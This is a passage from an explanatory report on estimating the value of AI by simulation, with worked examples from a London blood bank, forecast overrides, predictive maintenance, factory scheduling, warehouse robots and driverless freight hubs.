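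- **Drift.** Suppliers, materials and lighting change after the test. If sensitivity starts at 90 percent and loses two points a month, it averages about 78 percent over the first year, so the camera misses more than twice as many defects as a model with a fixed 90 percent predicts.
- **Dependence on input quality.** Farrington (2025), in *A Simulation-First Approach to AI Development*, recalls a Google tool that screened eye scans for diabetic damage in Thailand. The scans that nurses took were often too poor for it to analyse. A simulation of such a tool needs a third outcome besides a right or a wrong answer, namely no answer, and somebody has to deal with those cases.

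Replay captures clustering and poor inputs if the records include them, but it cannot capture downtime on equipment the plant has not yet installed. Analysts have to add those outages as separate events, as they would for any other machine.

### Simulating first: the London blood bank

Teams that build an AI usually gather data and train a model before they estimate its benefit. Farrington, a data scientist who worked on hospital blood supplies, recommends the reverse order, called *simulation-first*. The team simulates the workflow with synthetic predictions of varying quality to find out whether even perfect predictions would help. If not, there is little reason to build the AI. If so, the team can use the same runs to estimate how good the predictions must be. This matters most where data is hard to obtain, as in hospitals, where access to patient records can require long approvals.

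The method's main worked example is a blood bank, which resembles a warehouse of perishable goods. In *Many happy returns*, Farrington, Alimam and colleagues (2024) studied the laboratory that supplies the six University College London hospitals with platelets, the blood components that make clotting possible. Platelets keep for five to seven days after donation, and hospitals commonly waste 10 to 20 percent of them. The London laboratory wasted only 1.6 percent in 2015 to 2017, so it had little waste left to cut.

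Blood banks normally issue the oldest unit first. This is sensible if every unit reaches a patient, but wards in London returned about 8 percent of units unused. Suppose the laboratory has one unit that expires tonight and another with four days left, and a ward requests one as a precaution. Under the usual rule, the ward gets the unit that expires tonight and returns it the next day, when no one can use it. If the laboratory sends the fresher unit instead, it comes back with time left, and the older one can go to another patient today. Farrington and colleagues therefore proposed issuing the youngest unit when a model predicts a return, and the oldest unit otherwise.

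Each day in their simulation follows the same sequence. In the morning, an order arrives and wards request units. At midday, the previous day's unused units come back. Wards request more units in the afternoon, and the program discards expired units at the end of the day. If the stock runs out, the laboratory places an emergency order. The inputs came from the laboratory's records for 2015 and 2016. Average demand ranged from about 19 units on a Saturday to 33 on a Tuesday. The team estimated that 7 percent of units returned before expiry were unfit to be reissued.

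#### Runs with imaginary models

For each request, the program drew whether the unit would come back and then drew a synthetic prediction. The team simulated 10,000 years for each of the 121 combinations of sensitivity and specificity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At about 27 requests a day, that is nearly 100 million predictions per combination. Random draws are fast enough for this, but software that took one second per answer would need about three years per combination.

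With perfect predictions, waste fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent of the units received, and the service level stayed at 99.6 percent. Almost all of the remaining waste was returned units unfit for reuse, which no prediction can prevent. The new rule could not outperform the old one if the model wrongly predicted a return for more than 60 percent of the requests that ended in a transfusion.

That is a generous limit compared with the housing line, where false alarms on 2 percent of good parts already caused trouble. The blood bank can tolerate more false alarms because each one only means that the patient receives a fresher unit than necessary and an older one stays on the shelf a little longer, whereas in the factory somebody has to re-check the part.

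The runs also showed a larger saving that needed no AI, which a study that started by training a model might have missed. The laboratory had a standing daily order for platelets. When the simulated laboratory instead ordered according to its stock, the daily cost fell by 12 percent and the service level rose from 97.5 to 99.6 percent. Perfect predictions then reduced the cost by only another 0.5 percent. The cost is notional and counts a shortage as five times as bad as a wasted unit. The real laboratory would gain less because it already placed extra orders during the day. Perfect predictions reduced waste more than better ordering did, by 0.3 percentage points compared with 0.1.

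#### The trained model

The researchers then trained a model that combines many small decision trees, using 17,297 requests from February 2015 to December 2016. Each prediction relied on what the laboratory would have known an hour before the ward needed the platelets, or when the request arrived if that was later. The strongest predictor was the patient's latest platelet count (patients with higher counts were less likely to need the unit), followed by how far in advance the ward had made the request.

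On 9,353 requests from 2017 that it had not seen, the model reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.74. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that ended in a return than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, so 0.74 is a moderate result.

The AUROC does not measure how many platelets a hospital would save, and the simulation helped to connect the two. Earlier runs had shown that a false positive rate above 0.6 was useless, so the team compared candidate models only on the part of the ROC curve below that rate. It then chose the threshold with the lowest simulated waste. It also ran the model with platelets that arrive older, as at a medical centre in Pennsylvania, to see how the results would change elsewhere.

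| Simulated setting | Waste, oldest unit first | Waste, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| London deliveries, perfect predictions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| London deliveries, trained model | 0.91% | 0.78% |
| London deliveries, replay of real 2017 requests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| US deliveries, perfect predictions | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| US deliveries, trained model | 3.39% | about 3.0% |
| US deliveries, replay of real 2017 requests | 5.0% | 4.3% |

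The paper's main result is in the second row, a 14 percent reduction in waste with no loss of service. The waste rate falls by 0.13 percentage points, somewhat under half of what perfect predictions would save. Judging by its demand, the laboratory receives roughly 9,000 units a year, so the model would save about 12 units. At about £180 per wasted unit, based on national figures, that is about £2,000 a year, not counting the cost of connecting the software. The same model would be worth more in a hospital that receives older stock or gets more units back.

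The replay is a harder test than the synthetic runs because it used the actual requests and the trained model's own predictions. The synthetic runs assumed that every request was for a single unit, but 7 percent of the real requests in 2015 and 2016 were for more. The replay also showed a reduction. However, the fall from 1.2 to 1.1 percent in London comes from a single year, and because the figures are rounded to one decimal place, the relative reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 percent.

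Two assumptions probably make the estimate too favourable. The simulated laboratory could give any unit to any patient, but real staff try to match blood groups, so they often have fewer units to choose from. The simulated staff also followed the rule every time.

The hospital did not install the model. When the paper appeared, the laboratory was considering the new issuing rule and exploring a version that used simple hand-written rules based on the model's findings and the staff's knowledge. This version would avoid the need to integrate several software systems to get live predictions. In August 2025, Farrington wrote that the policy was "being tested further", but gave no results from actual use.

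Such results are rare in transfusion medicine. For *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Transfusion Medicine*, Maynard, Farrington and colleagues searched for studies published from 2022 to June 2025. Of the 1,243 records they found, only three studies reported an AI that staff had used prospectively as part of their workflow.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

The assumption of full compliance is easy to relax. If an AI flags 80 percent of the true cases and staff act on 60 percent of its flags, the system as a whole deals with 48 percent of them:

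effective sensitivity = sensitivity × chance that staff act = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

This assumes that staff ignore correct flags as often as false ones. Experienced staff who can tell when a flag looks wrong will lose less.

In the blood bank, for example, staff who ignore a predicted return issue the oldest unit, as they did before. If they ignore 40 percent of predictions, a model with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 performs like one with 0.42 and 0.18. Farrington and colleagues already simulated a grid of such combinations, so their results would give the loss from partial compliance with hardly any new work.

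The 60 percent compliance rate is harder to choose, because compliance may depend on the AI's own errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 parts are defective. A camera with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent raises about 28 flags, 8 of them correct. If the plant lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises to 90 percent and specificity falls to 95 percent, the camera raises about 59 flags, 9 of them correct. The share of correct flags falls from more than one in four to fewer than one in six. If this leads the technician to act on 53 percent of flags or fewer, effective sensitivity drops below its original 0.48, and the plant catches fewer defects than before. A simulation that kept compliance at 60 percent would instead show the lower threshold catching more defects.

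People sometimes ignore a system for reasons other than false alarms. *Present Status and Future Growth of Advanced Maintenance Technology and Strategy* (Jin, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports on surveys and site visits at American manufacturers. At some smaller firms, operators distrusted monitoring technology because of false alarms, while others felt that it was taking over part of their job. Operators at an aerospace manufacturer ignored an early-warning system that was accurate and seldom raised false alarms, and Jin and colleagues could not determine why. An analyst therefore cannot calculate compliance from the error rates alone.

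Managers can also withdraw a system that works. The same aerospace plant ran a short daily test on a group of machine tools for a year, which took time away from production. No machine failed that year, so the plant dropped the test. Then one of the machines had the kind of failure the test was meant to detect. A simulation that compares ten years with the AI against ten years without it assumes that the company will keep using a system that may seem useless in its first year.

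#### Staff who are too busy

Sometimes staff are willing to act on a warning but get to it too late. Farrington describes a model that identified hospital patients who might benefit from palliative care planning. In simulations, the model was of limited use because staff were often too busy to respond before patients went home. Similarly, an accurate early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may not help if the intensive care unit has no free bed.

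In these cases, a fixed compliance rate is the wrong tool. The analyst can model the staff as a resource with a queue and let the program work out how many warnings they reach in time. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes on average to deal with a warning, and a warning is useful only if the technician starts on it within half an hour. With random arrivals and exponential working times, the share that waits longer than a time t is

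u × e^(−(μ − λ)t),

where λ is the number of warnings an hour, μ the number the technician can handle in an hour, and u is λ/μ. With three warnings an hour, the technician starts on 89 percent of them in time. With five an hour, the share falls to 49 percent. If the AI's sensitivity is 80 percent, its effective sensitivity falls from 0.71 to 0.40, although the technician trusts it as much as before and never takes a break.

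Training may help when staff distrust the AI, but a technician who is too busy needs fewer false alarms or help from a colleague. An analyst can test both of these changes in the model if it represents the technician's time explicitly.

### People who override the forecast

A user can only accept or reject a flag, but a planner can also adjust a forecast or a proposed order, for example by changing 500 to 450 or 700. Planners often do this, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed.

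*Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, by Fildes and Goodwin, follows the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company for about 15 years. In 2004 the company used commercial software with conventional statistical methods to forecast monthly demand for around 350 products. Staff first adjusted the software's forecasts until they "looked right", for example by shortening the sales history or dragging the trend line with a mouse. They then took the adjusted forecasts to 17 monthly review meetings, where product managers changed many of them again in response to market news. The meetings alone took about 80 person-hours a month.

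The company kept no record of the software's original forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin reconstructed them with a similar program. The first round of changes made almost no difference to the median error, which was 14.8 percent for the reconstructed baselines and 14.5 percent for those that staff had adjusted. In the second round, staff changed 62.3 percent of the baselines. This cut the median error from 17.3 to 14.3 percent, but only 51.3 percent of the changed forecasts became more accurate.

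When managers lowered a forecast, the average error fell by about 20 percent. When they raised one, it grew by about 11 percent, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to over-optimism. Farrington cites this study as a case in which staff overrode highly accurate forecasts and made them worse. In the study, however, changes made to account for market news improved accuracy overall.

A single override rate is therefore too crude for a simulation. The analyst can instead sample the direction and size of each change from the company's past changes, which preserves users' tendency to raise forecasts too far. This requires a log of the software's original forecasts, which this company did not have.

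*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, published by KLU, a logistics university in Germany, summarises a larger study, of 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a large European grocer. The results were similar: on average, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate, and optimism was again a source of error.

#### When an override causes the next one

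Some overrides depend on whether a product has recently run out. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for perishable products at an upmarket European chain, where software proposes each order and store staff can change it. Staff ordered less than the software proposed in 21 percent of cases when the product had run out in the previous week, compared with 15 percent when it had not.

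Managers tended to cut the software's proposed orders after a stockout, even though an empty shelf suggests that the shop needs more. The researchers attribute this to censorship bias, the habit of treating sales as if they were demand. Suppose a shop could sell 20 punnets of strawberries a day but has only 15. The software allows for the lost sales and proposes 20. The manager remembers that the shop sold 15, orders 15, and the shelf empties again. In the chain's data, cutting an order raised the risk of a stockout more after a previous stockout than at other times.

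To reproduce this loop, a model must make the chance of a cut depend on whether the product has recently run out, rather than use a constant override rate. This takes one extra rule in a discrete-event or agent-based model.

The researchers simulated a remedy in which the software blocks any cut that follows a recent stockout. It reduced the stockouts that staff had caused and required little extra stock. This estimate depends on staff accepting the block. A main reason employees at the pharmaceutical company liked the software was that they could easily change forecasts. People who can no longer change the order may work around the block or stop supporting the system.

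#### Overrides that pay

Staff sometimes have information that the software lacks, such as news of a local festival or a supplier's strike, and sometimes they have different aims. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 combinations of product and store in a supermarket chain, and finds that store managers consistently changed the timing of the automated orders. It suggests that managers depart from the software's advice when their incentives differ from its goal of minimising cost, or when they think the software performs poorly. If the software's costs leave out something that matters in the store, a simulation that assumes perfect compliance may represent a store that performs worse than one where managers adjust the orders.

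The best evidence in favour of overriding comes from a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. The company let merchants change the forecasts that fed its ordering algorithm, and profit was 4.92 percent higher on average than when the algorithm ran without human intervention. The gain varied with the product's margin, its stage in the life cycle and the size of the supplier. The experiment also confirmed that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily increase profit.

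That last finding may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. The grocery and pharmaceutical results concern forecast accuracy, whereas the spare-parts result concerns money, and an error that leaves a cheap item on the shelf costs far less than one that loses the sale of an expensive item. An analyst can calculate profit directly by simulating the AI scenario with and without the staff's usual overrides. If the two runs differ greatly, the estimate depends on how staff behave, and the company may want to measure that behavior before it buys the system.

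Past behaviour may also be a poor guide when the software changes. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. People responded more strongly to a bad forecast if they believed it came from an AI, even when the two systems performed identically. They also made smaller changes as the system improved. McKinley and colleagues attribute the stronger reaction to higher expectations of AI.

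A retailer that bases the rate at which planners override the AI on its old software is likely to set it too low for the first months if the AI makes visible mistakes, and too high for later years if the AI gets better. An analyst can run the model with a rate that starts high and declines, but the speed of the decline is a guess until planners have used the system for a while.

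## Studies of AI in factories, warehouses and freight

Researchers have developed simulation furthest for predictive maintenance, in which AI software monitors signs of wear, such as a machine's vibration or temperature, and staff repair the machine when the data suggests it will soon fail. The older alternatives are corrective maintenance, or repairing a machine after it fails, and preventive maintenance, or servicing it on a fixed schedule. To save money, an AI warning system has to cost less overall than the cheaper of these two.

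### What a failure warning is worth

*Modeling the Business Value of a Predictive Maintenance System* (2021), by the General Motors engineers Garner, Santanna and Sadjadi, describes a general method for estimating that value. They wrote it for vehicle fleets, but it applies to any machine with parts that staff can replace. It combines four smaller models, which cover how the part wears out, how well the software detects wear, what staff do about a warning, and what that costs.

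For wear, they suggest the Weibull distribution, which reliability engineers commonly use. The share of parts that have failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β),

where η (eta) sets the scale, since 63 percent of parts have failed by age η, and β (beta) sets the shape. If β is below 1, most failures come early, from manufacturing faults. If it is above 1, parts become more likely to fail as they age. Engineers estimate both numbers by running parts until they fail, or from warranty records.

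The detection model is a confusion matrix if the software only reports "healthy" or "faulty", and a distribution of errors if it estimates how much life a part has left. The third model is a fixed rule for responding to each output, such as replacing the part immediately, inspecting it first, ignoring warnings about parts that are nearly new, or replacing every part that reaches a certain age. The cost model gives each action a price and a result, because a repair can fail.

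A Monte Carlo simulation follows one new vehicle through its life. At each step, the program draws the part's true condition and the software's output given that condition, applies the rule and adds the cost. It repeats this for many vehicles, with and without the software, and the difference in average cost is the software's value.

In the paper's example, an inspection costs $10, a replacement $100 and a failure on the road $1,000. The part has β = 1.3 and η = 500,000 miles, and the vehicle lasts 100,000 miles. The formula gives a failure probability of about 12 percent, so corrective maintenance, which replaces parts only after they fail, costs roughly $120 per vehicle. Replacing every part once, at 50,000 miles, costs about $200, because the replacement costs $100 and prevents few failures. Corrective maintenance is therefore the right baseline for judging a warning system. A perfect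 system would turn each $1,000 failure into a $100 replacement and save almost $110 per vehicle.

That saving would pay for about 11 unnecessary inspections over the life of the vehicle. The software in the example checks the part once per mile, so if its errors were independent from one mile to the next, a false-alarm rate of just over 0.01 percent per check would use up the whole saving. A vendor's false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the vendor also specifies how often the system checks.

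Garner and colleagues simulated many combinations of sensitivity and false-alarm rate. For most of them, the cheapest rule was to inspect the part before replacing it, because an inspection costs a tenth as much as a replacement. Replacing the part without inspection was best only when the software was almost always right. When the software performed poorly enough, using it at all cost more than waiting for failures. A development team can use results like these to set minimum requirements for its software before building it, much as Farrington's team did for the blood bank.

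The ranking depends heavily on the prices. The more a failure costs relative to a replacement, the more the warning is worth. But this framework takes the cost of a failure as an input. A manager can estimate that cost from towing and repair bills when a van breaks down on the road, but for a machine on a production line it depends on the other machines.

### How many false alarms are too many

The effect of false alarms is easy to calculate in hours of downtime. Suppose a plant monitors ten machines for ten weeks, and a failure is approaching in two of those 100 machine-weeks. An unexpected failure stops a machine for 10 hours, and a planned repair stops it for 2 hours. A false alarm also stops it for 2 hours, because a technician has to open the machine to find that nothing is wrong. The software has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so on average it catches 1.6 of the two failures.

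| Hours lost in 100 machine-weeks | No warnings | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected failures | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Planned repairs | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 26.8 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the system saves 3 hours. At 10 percent, the plant would be better off without it. The break-even rate is

f = s × p × (D − d) / ((1 − p) × a),

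where s is the sensitivity, p the share of machine-weeks with an approaching failure, D the hours lost to a failure, d the hours for a planned repair and a the hours for a false alarm. With these numbers, f is about 6.5 percent.

Because failures are rare, the software has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a failure. If only one week in 100 had an approaching failure, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall to 3.2 percent. If a technician could dismiss a false alarm in half an hour, it would rise to 26 percent. If the software checked every working day instead of every week, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per check, the plant would lose more than 50 hours.

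If staff ignore true and false warnings equally often, the break-even false-alarm rate does not change. If they act on 60 percent of warnings, the saving at a 5 percent false-alarm rate falls from 3 hours to 1.8. Above the break-even rate, ignoring some warnings reduces the time lost.

Published error rates compare well with this threshold, but they come from different conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports a model that missed one of 25 engines in need of maintenance and raised three false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. In the plant above, the same rates would reduce downtime from 20 hours to about 12.5. But a quarter of the test engines needed maintenance, compared with one machine-week in 50 in the plant, so eight in nine warnings were correct in the test and only one in three would be correct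 in the plant. Staff who see mostly false warnings may stop responding, as operators at some American manufacturers did.

The result can look very different in money. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes that a missed failure on a computer-controlled machine tool costs $25,000 and a false alarm $500. If a planned repair also costs $500, the software in the example pays for itself as long as it raises false alarms in fewer than 80 percent of healthy weeks. According to the study, a missed failure usually costs 20 to 100 times as much as a false alarm, depending on how critical the machine is. At 20 times, the break-even rate falls to 31 percent.

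These ratios are based on the assumption that a false alarm costs little more than a technician's time and some standard parts. That is reasonable if the technician can check the machine between shifts. On a machine that runs around the clock and limits the plant's output, two hours of unnecessary downtime also mean two hours of lost production.

### From one machine to a whole line

Downtime matters less away from the bottleneck, because the other machines have spare capacity and can catch up. How much less depends on the stock between the machines. Suppose a cutting machine that can make 72 parts an hour feeds a packing machine that can handle 60. For every hour that packing is stopped, the line loses 60 parts that it cannot make up later. When cutting stops, packing continues until it runs out of parts. With 120 parts in stock, the line loses no output during a two-hour repair of the cutting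 machine, and cutting then rebuilds the stock in 10 hours. A 10-hour failure uses up the stock after two hours, and the line loses 480 parts.

The next table applies this to the 100 machine-weeks above. System A detects 80 percent of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. System B detects 95 percent but has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The calculation assumes that failures occur on one machine at a time and that the stops are far enough apart for the stock to recover.

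| Parts lost in 100 machine-weeks | No warnings | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing machine (the bottleneck) | 1,200 | 1,020 | 1,464 |
| Cutting machine, 120 parts in stock | 960 | 192 | 48 |
| Cutting machine, 600 parts in stock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System B is the better choice for the cutting machine, but using it on the packing machine is worse than using no system. With 600 parts in stock, neither system is worth buying for the cutting machine, although both would reduce its downtime or catch its failures.

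NIST built its discrete-event simulator for comparisons of this kind on lines too complicated to calculate by hand. In *A Simulation-Based Approach to Assess Condition Monitoring-Enabled Maintenance in Manufacturing* (2024), Dadfarnia, Drozdov and colleagues used it to test condition monitoring systems, which track the state of equipment with sensors and software. They varied the line's layout and maintenance policy to see how each system changed the performance of the whole line. Layout and policy both strongly affect how well a monitoring system works, so the researchers recommend evaluating it again during deployment.

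NIST describes three comparisons that the method allows. A plant can compare algorithms under the same maintenance policy, on both their accuracy and the resulting output or product quality. It can compare policies, such as regular inspections against repairs triggered by a machine's condition. It can also test one policy on several layouts. The first comparison is the most useful to a buyer because it can reveal cases like the one in the table, where the algorithm that catches more failures leads to lower output.

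An earlier discrete-event study, *Assessing asset monitoring levels for maintenance operations* (Alabdulkarim, Ball and Tiwari, 2015), compared levels of monitoring and concluded that a higher level does not necessarily make equipment available for more of the time. This can happen, for example, when technicians or spare parts are in short supply. If a repair has to wait three days for a part, software that detects the fault an hour earlier saves at most an hour.

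### Wrong predictions on a 15-station line

The most detailed simulation of wrong predictions on a production line is *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Imperfect Predictive Maintenance Models in Discrete Manufacturing* (Gutschi, Furian and Voessner, 2023), from Graz University of Technology in Austria. It models an invented line of 15 stations, some with several machines working in parallel, joined by 14 conveyor belts that also serve as buffers. Small faults, which the software cannot predict, stop the machines about every six hours for eight minutes on average. The software can predict larger failures of two components, the spindle and the feed axis.

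The simulation gives each of these components a true condition, which deteriorates as the machine works, and a reported condition, which comes from the monitoring software. When the two agree, the software triggers a repair in time. When the reported condition is worse than the true one, the repair comes early and wastes some of the component's remaining life. When the reported condition is better, the component fails without warning.

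When a machine fails unexpectedly, someone has to notice, call the maintenance staff, find the cause and get the spare parts before the repair can start. A correct warning lets the staff prepare while the machine is still running. Based on the study's averages, preparation takes about 5.2 hours and the repair 4.4, so a correct warning more than halves the stoppage.

Gutschi and colleagues simulated 10 years of production and repeated each scenario 50 times. They discarded an additional initial year, during which the line reached its normal state. The baseline was the same line with no predictions. They then added perfect predictions to the components step by step, starting with those identified in the simulation as part of bottlenecks.

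| | No predictions | Perfect predictions on 70% of components |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per year | 477,533 | 502,551 |
| Maintenance staff hours per year | 6,360 | 3,735 |

Output rose by 5.2 percent, from about 90 to 95 parts an hour, and staff hours fell by 41 percent. Output rose most when 40 and 70 percent of the components had predictions, while staff hours fell most at 20, 50 and 70 percent. A plant that stopped at 20 percent would have saved labour without making many more parts. The bottleneck moved as machines became more reliable, so recalculating it and updating the priorities after each step brought some of the output gains earlier.

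Next, the researchers kept the share of components with predictions at 70 percent and varied the shares of early and missed warnings from 0 to 100 percent. Missed failures reduced output and increased staff hours more than early warnings did. This follows largely from the model's design, because an early warning only brings forward the repair of a component that is already worn, which requires a short planned stop. The software never raises an alarm about a sound machine, the error that ruined the saving in the break-even calculation. The study also leaves out the cost of replacing components too soon, which Gutschi and colleagues note could be enormous if the parts are expensive.

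Another assumption probably makes the gain too large. The simulated plant has unlimited maintenance staff and spare parts, always on site, so no repair waits for a technician who is busy elsewhere. A plant with two technicians would sometimes receive a warning and be unable to act before the failure. But waiting for technicians would also lengthen unexpected failures in the baseline, so the net effect is uncertain without more runs.

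### What later studies add

Evidence of this kind is still thin for factories. In *Comprehensive evaluations of condition monitoring-based technologies in industrial maintenance* (2025), Dadfarnia, Sharp and Herrmann reviewed research from 2001 to 2023 and found 465 relevant articles, of which 42 met their criteria. Few of these concerned manufacturing; more covered energy systems and transport. Many studies left out details of the monitoring system or the maintenance rules. The studies also measured performance, costs and uncertainty so differently that the reviewers found them hard to compare directly, so a plant manager cannot simply look up the typical gain from predictive maintenance.

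Garner and colleagues cite consultancies' figures for typical gains, with McKinsey quoting 20 percent less downtime and Deloitte quoting 25 percent lower costs and 70 percent fewer breakdowns. Whether a given plant achieves such gains has to be measured after installation.

*Simulating the Dynamic Interaction between Fleet Performance and Maintenance Processes* (Werner, 2025) includes a feedback that the earlier models omit. It simulates four search-and-rescue helicopters, with the number and type of missions based on British coastguard records. A machine-learning model predicts how much life each helicopter's engine has left, and these predictions determine when helicopters enter a discrete-event model of the repair shop. If repairs take longer than planned, the remaining helicopters fly more missions, wear out faster and arrive at the shop sooner. The same could happen in a factory with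 several similar machines, but a model that treats each machine separately, as the break-even calculation does, would not include this effect.

In Werner's simulation, managers can also send a helicopter for repair earlier than the prediction requires when the shop is quiet. This is possible only if the warning system estimates remaining life rather than just raising an alarm.

*Branching out* (2026) considers whether to replace several components at the same time. In its cost model, each planned stop has a fixed cost, and each component adds its own. If a stop costs $400 and each of two components costs $100, replacing them together costs $600, compared with $1,000 for two separate stops. A prediction that one component has a month left can therefore be useful when another is being repaired. The model assumes every replacement is perfect and takes no time, so it cannot show how the policy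 would affect a line's output.

Researchers use simulation to train AI as well as to evaluate it. *Optimizing Predictive Maintenance in Intelligent Manufacturing* (2025) trained an AI planner to choose between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement, at costs of $0, $100, $500 and $2,000. It trained and evaluated the planner on artificial data because real failure records are rare, expensive and commercially sensitive. It set the failure rate at 2 percent, mainly to provide enough failures for training. A plant with a lower failure rate would have less to gain from the planner, and a larger share of the alarms there would probably be false.

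### Scheduling jobs in a factory

An AI scheduler decides which job a machine does next, so its benefit comes from a better order of work rather than faster stations. Werner describes simulators as test beds in which software learns a strategy through reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for good results. Werner cites Eriksson and colleagues (2022), who used a simulator to find schedules for a manufacturing cell with robots, and Frye and colleagues (2019), who predicted how long each workpiece would take in a simulated machine shop.

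Predictions of working time are useful because short jobs can go first. Suppose a machine receives 5.4 jobs an hour at random. Half of them take 5 minutes and half take 15, so the machine is busy 90 percent of the time. Nobody knows for certain beforehand which jobs are short. An AI sorts the waiting jobs into "short" and "long," and the machine takes the ones marked short first. Queueing theory gives the average waiting time exactly:

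| How the machine chooses the next job | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 56 |
| Foreman's guess, right 70% of the time | 48 |
| AI prediction, right 80% of the time | 45 |
| Perfect prediction | 40 |

The AI cuts the average wait by 20 percent compared with taking jobs in order of arrival, but by less than 7 percent compared with an experienced foreman who already guesses fairly well. The choice of baseline therefore matters more here than the accuracy of the AI. Order of arrival is an easy baseline to program, but few plants with an experienced foreman work that way.

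The average wait improves, but long jobs wait longer. With perfect predictions, short jobs wait about 7 minutes and long jobs wait 73, which is 17 minutes longer than before. If the long jobs have tight delivery dates, the service level may fall. Throughput stays at 5.4 jobs an hour in every row because the machine can keep up with all the jobs.

Real schedulers can also affect throughput, mainly by grouping similar jobs so that the machine needs fewer changeovers. The gain depends on how long a changeover takes and how many jobs are waiting to be grouped. A simulated plant that always has many jobs waiting will therefore show a larger gain than one that runs at 60 percent of capacity.

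NIST has started a project, *Trustworthy Super Intelligence in Manufacturing*, to develop evaluation methods and run benchmark studies for AI at several levels of a factory, from quality inspection on a single machine to scheduling a whole site. AI inspection has already reached some production lines, including one for kitchen hoods in Turkey.

### Robots in a warehouse

In many large warehouses, robots carry shelves to a person who takes out the ordered items. The robots then return the shelves and fetch others. AI in these systems chooses the robots' routes and assigns each shelf to a robot. Amazon, which had a million robots in its warehouses by the middle of 2025, introduced an AI system that year to coordinate them and expected it to reduce their travel time by 10 percent.

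The effect of such an improvement on the number of orders depends on how many robots serve each person. Suppose a picker needs 30 seconds per shelf on average, with random (exponential) variation, and a robot needs 4 minutes to return one shelf and bring the next. The picker can handle at most 120 shelves an hour and sits idle whenever all the robots are away. With N robots, and with a as the travel time divided by the picking time (here 8), the picker is idle for a share

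(a^N/N!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^N/N!)

of the time. The baseline is the warehouse with its present routes, and the AI scenario shortens each trip by 10 percent, to 3 minutes 36 seconds.

| Robots per picker | Shelves per hour, baseline | Shelves per hour, AI routes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.2 | 78.8 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 105.4 | 109.6 | 4.0% |
| 15 | 118.9 | 119.5 | 0.5% |

With 15 robots, the picker is the bottleneck, so better routes hardly matter. The warehouse could still benefit by using fewer robots. With AI routes, nine robots bring 104 shelves an hour, almost as many as ten did without them.

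Robots block one another in the aisles, so each additional robot slows down the rest, but the formula assumes that the average trip time doesn't depend on the number of robots. This is a good reason to simulate every robot's position and route. The slowdown also makes it hard to apply one warehouse's figure for saved travel time to another. If the AI saves time mainly by preventing traffic jams, a warehouse with few robots will save less than 10 percent, and a crowded one may save more.

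In warehouses, the choice of baseline can change the result even more than in scheduling. A company whose workers now walk between shelves will compare the robots with that manual operation, and most of the gain will come from the robots and the new layout rather than from the AI that directs them. To isolate the AI's share, the analyst needs a third scenario in which simple rules direct the same robots, such as sending the nearest free one.

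### Driverless trucks between hubs

The largest of these studies concern freight. Long motorway trips are easier to automate than city driving, so several companies plan to use driverless trucks only between transfer hubs near the motorway. A human driver brings the trailer to the first hub, a driverless truck takes it to a hub near the destination, and another human driver delivers it. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2023) estimates what such a network could save in the United States. The work was done at the Georgia Institute of Technology and grew out of an earlier study with the logistics company Ryder.

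The study uses optimisation instead of simulation. A program receives a list of full truckloads, each with an origin, a destination and a planned departure time. It chooses which loads go through the hubs, which driverless truck carries each load, and when, to minimise the total cost. Loads may leave somewhat earlier or later than planned, which makes it easier to find a return load for the truck. The program can handle up to 200 hubs and more than 6,000 loads over four weeks.

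In the baseline, a regular truck takes each load directly to its destination and drives back empty. Lee and colleagues chose orders for which this happens in practice. The AI appears in the model only as a lower cost per mile, since there is no driver to pay. An earlier paper on the same network, *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2021), assumed a discount of 25 percent in its main case and tried values up to 40 percent.

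Lee and colleagues report that the Ryder study found savings of 27 to 40 percent for the southeastern United States. Multichannel Merchant's *Georgia Tech/Ryder*, a trade report on the Ryder-commissioned work, gives 29 to 40 percent. The 2021 paper found that savings for the whole system were often larger than the discount on driverless miles, although human drivers still did part of every trip. It attributes the difference to the network's greater flexibility.

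To see where that extra saving comes from, suppose a customer ships a load 500 miles, with a hub 25 miles from each end. In the baseline, a truck drives 1,000 miles, half of them empty. In the network, human drivers carry the load for 50 miles, which Lee and colleagues' cost formula counts as 67 miles if a quarter of local driving is empty. The driverless truck carries the load 450 miles between the hubs, then either returns empty or drives 50 miles to pick up another load.

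| Saving compared with the baseline | Driverless miles cost the same | 25% cheaper | 40% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck returns empty | 3% | 26% | 39% |
| Next load is 50 miles away | 43% | 56% | 63% |

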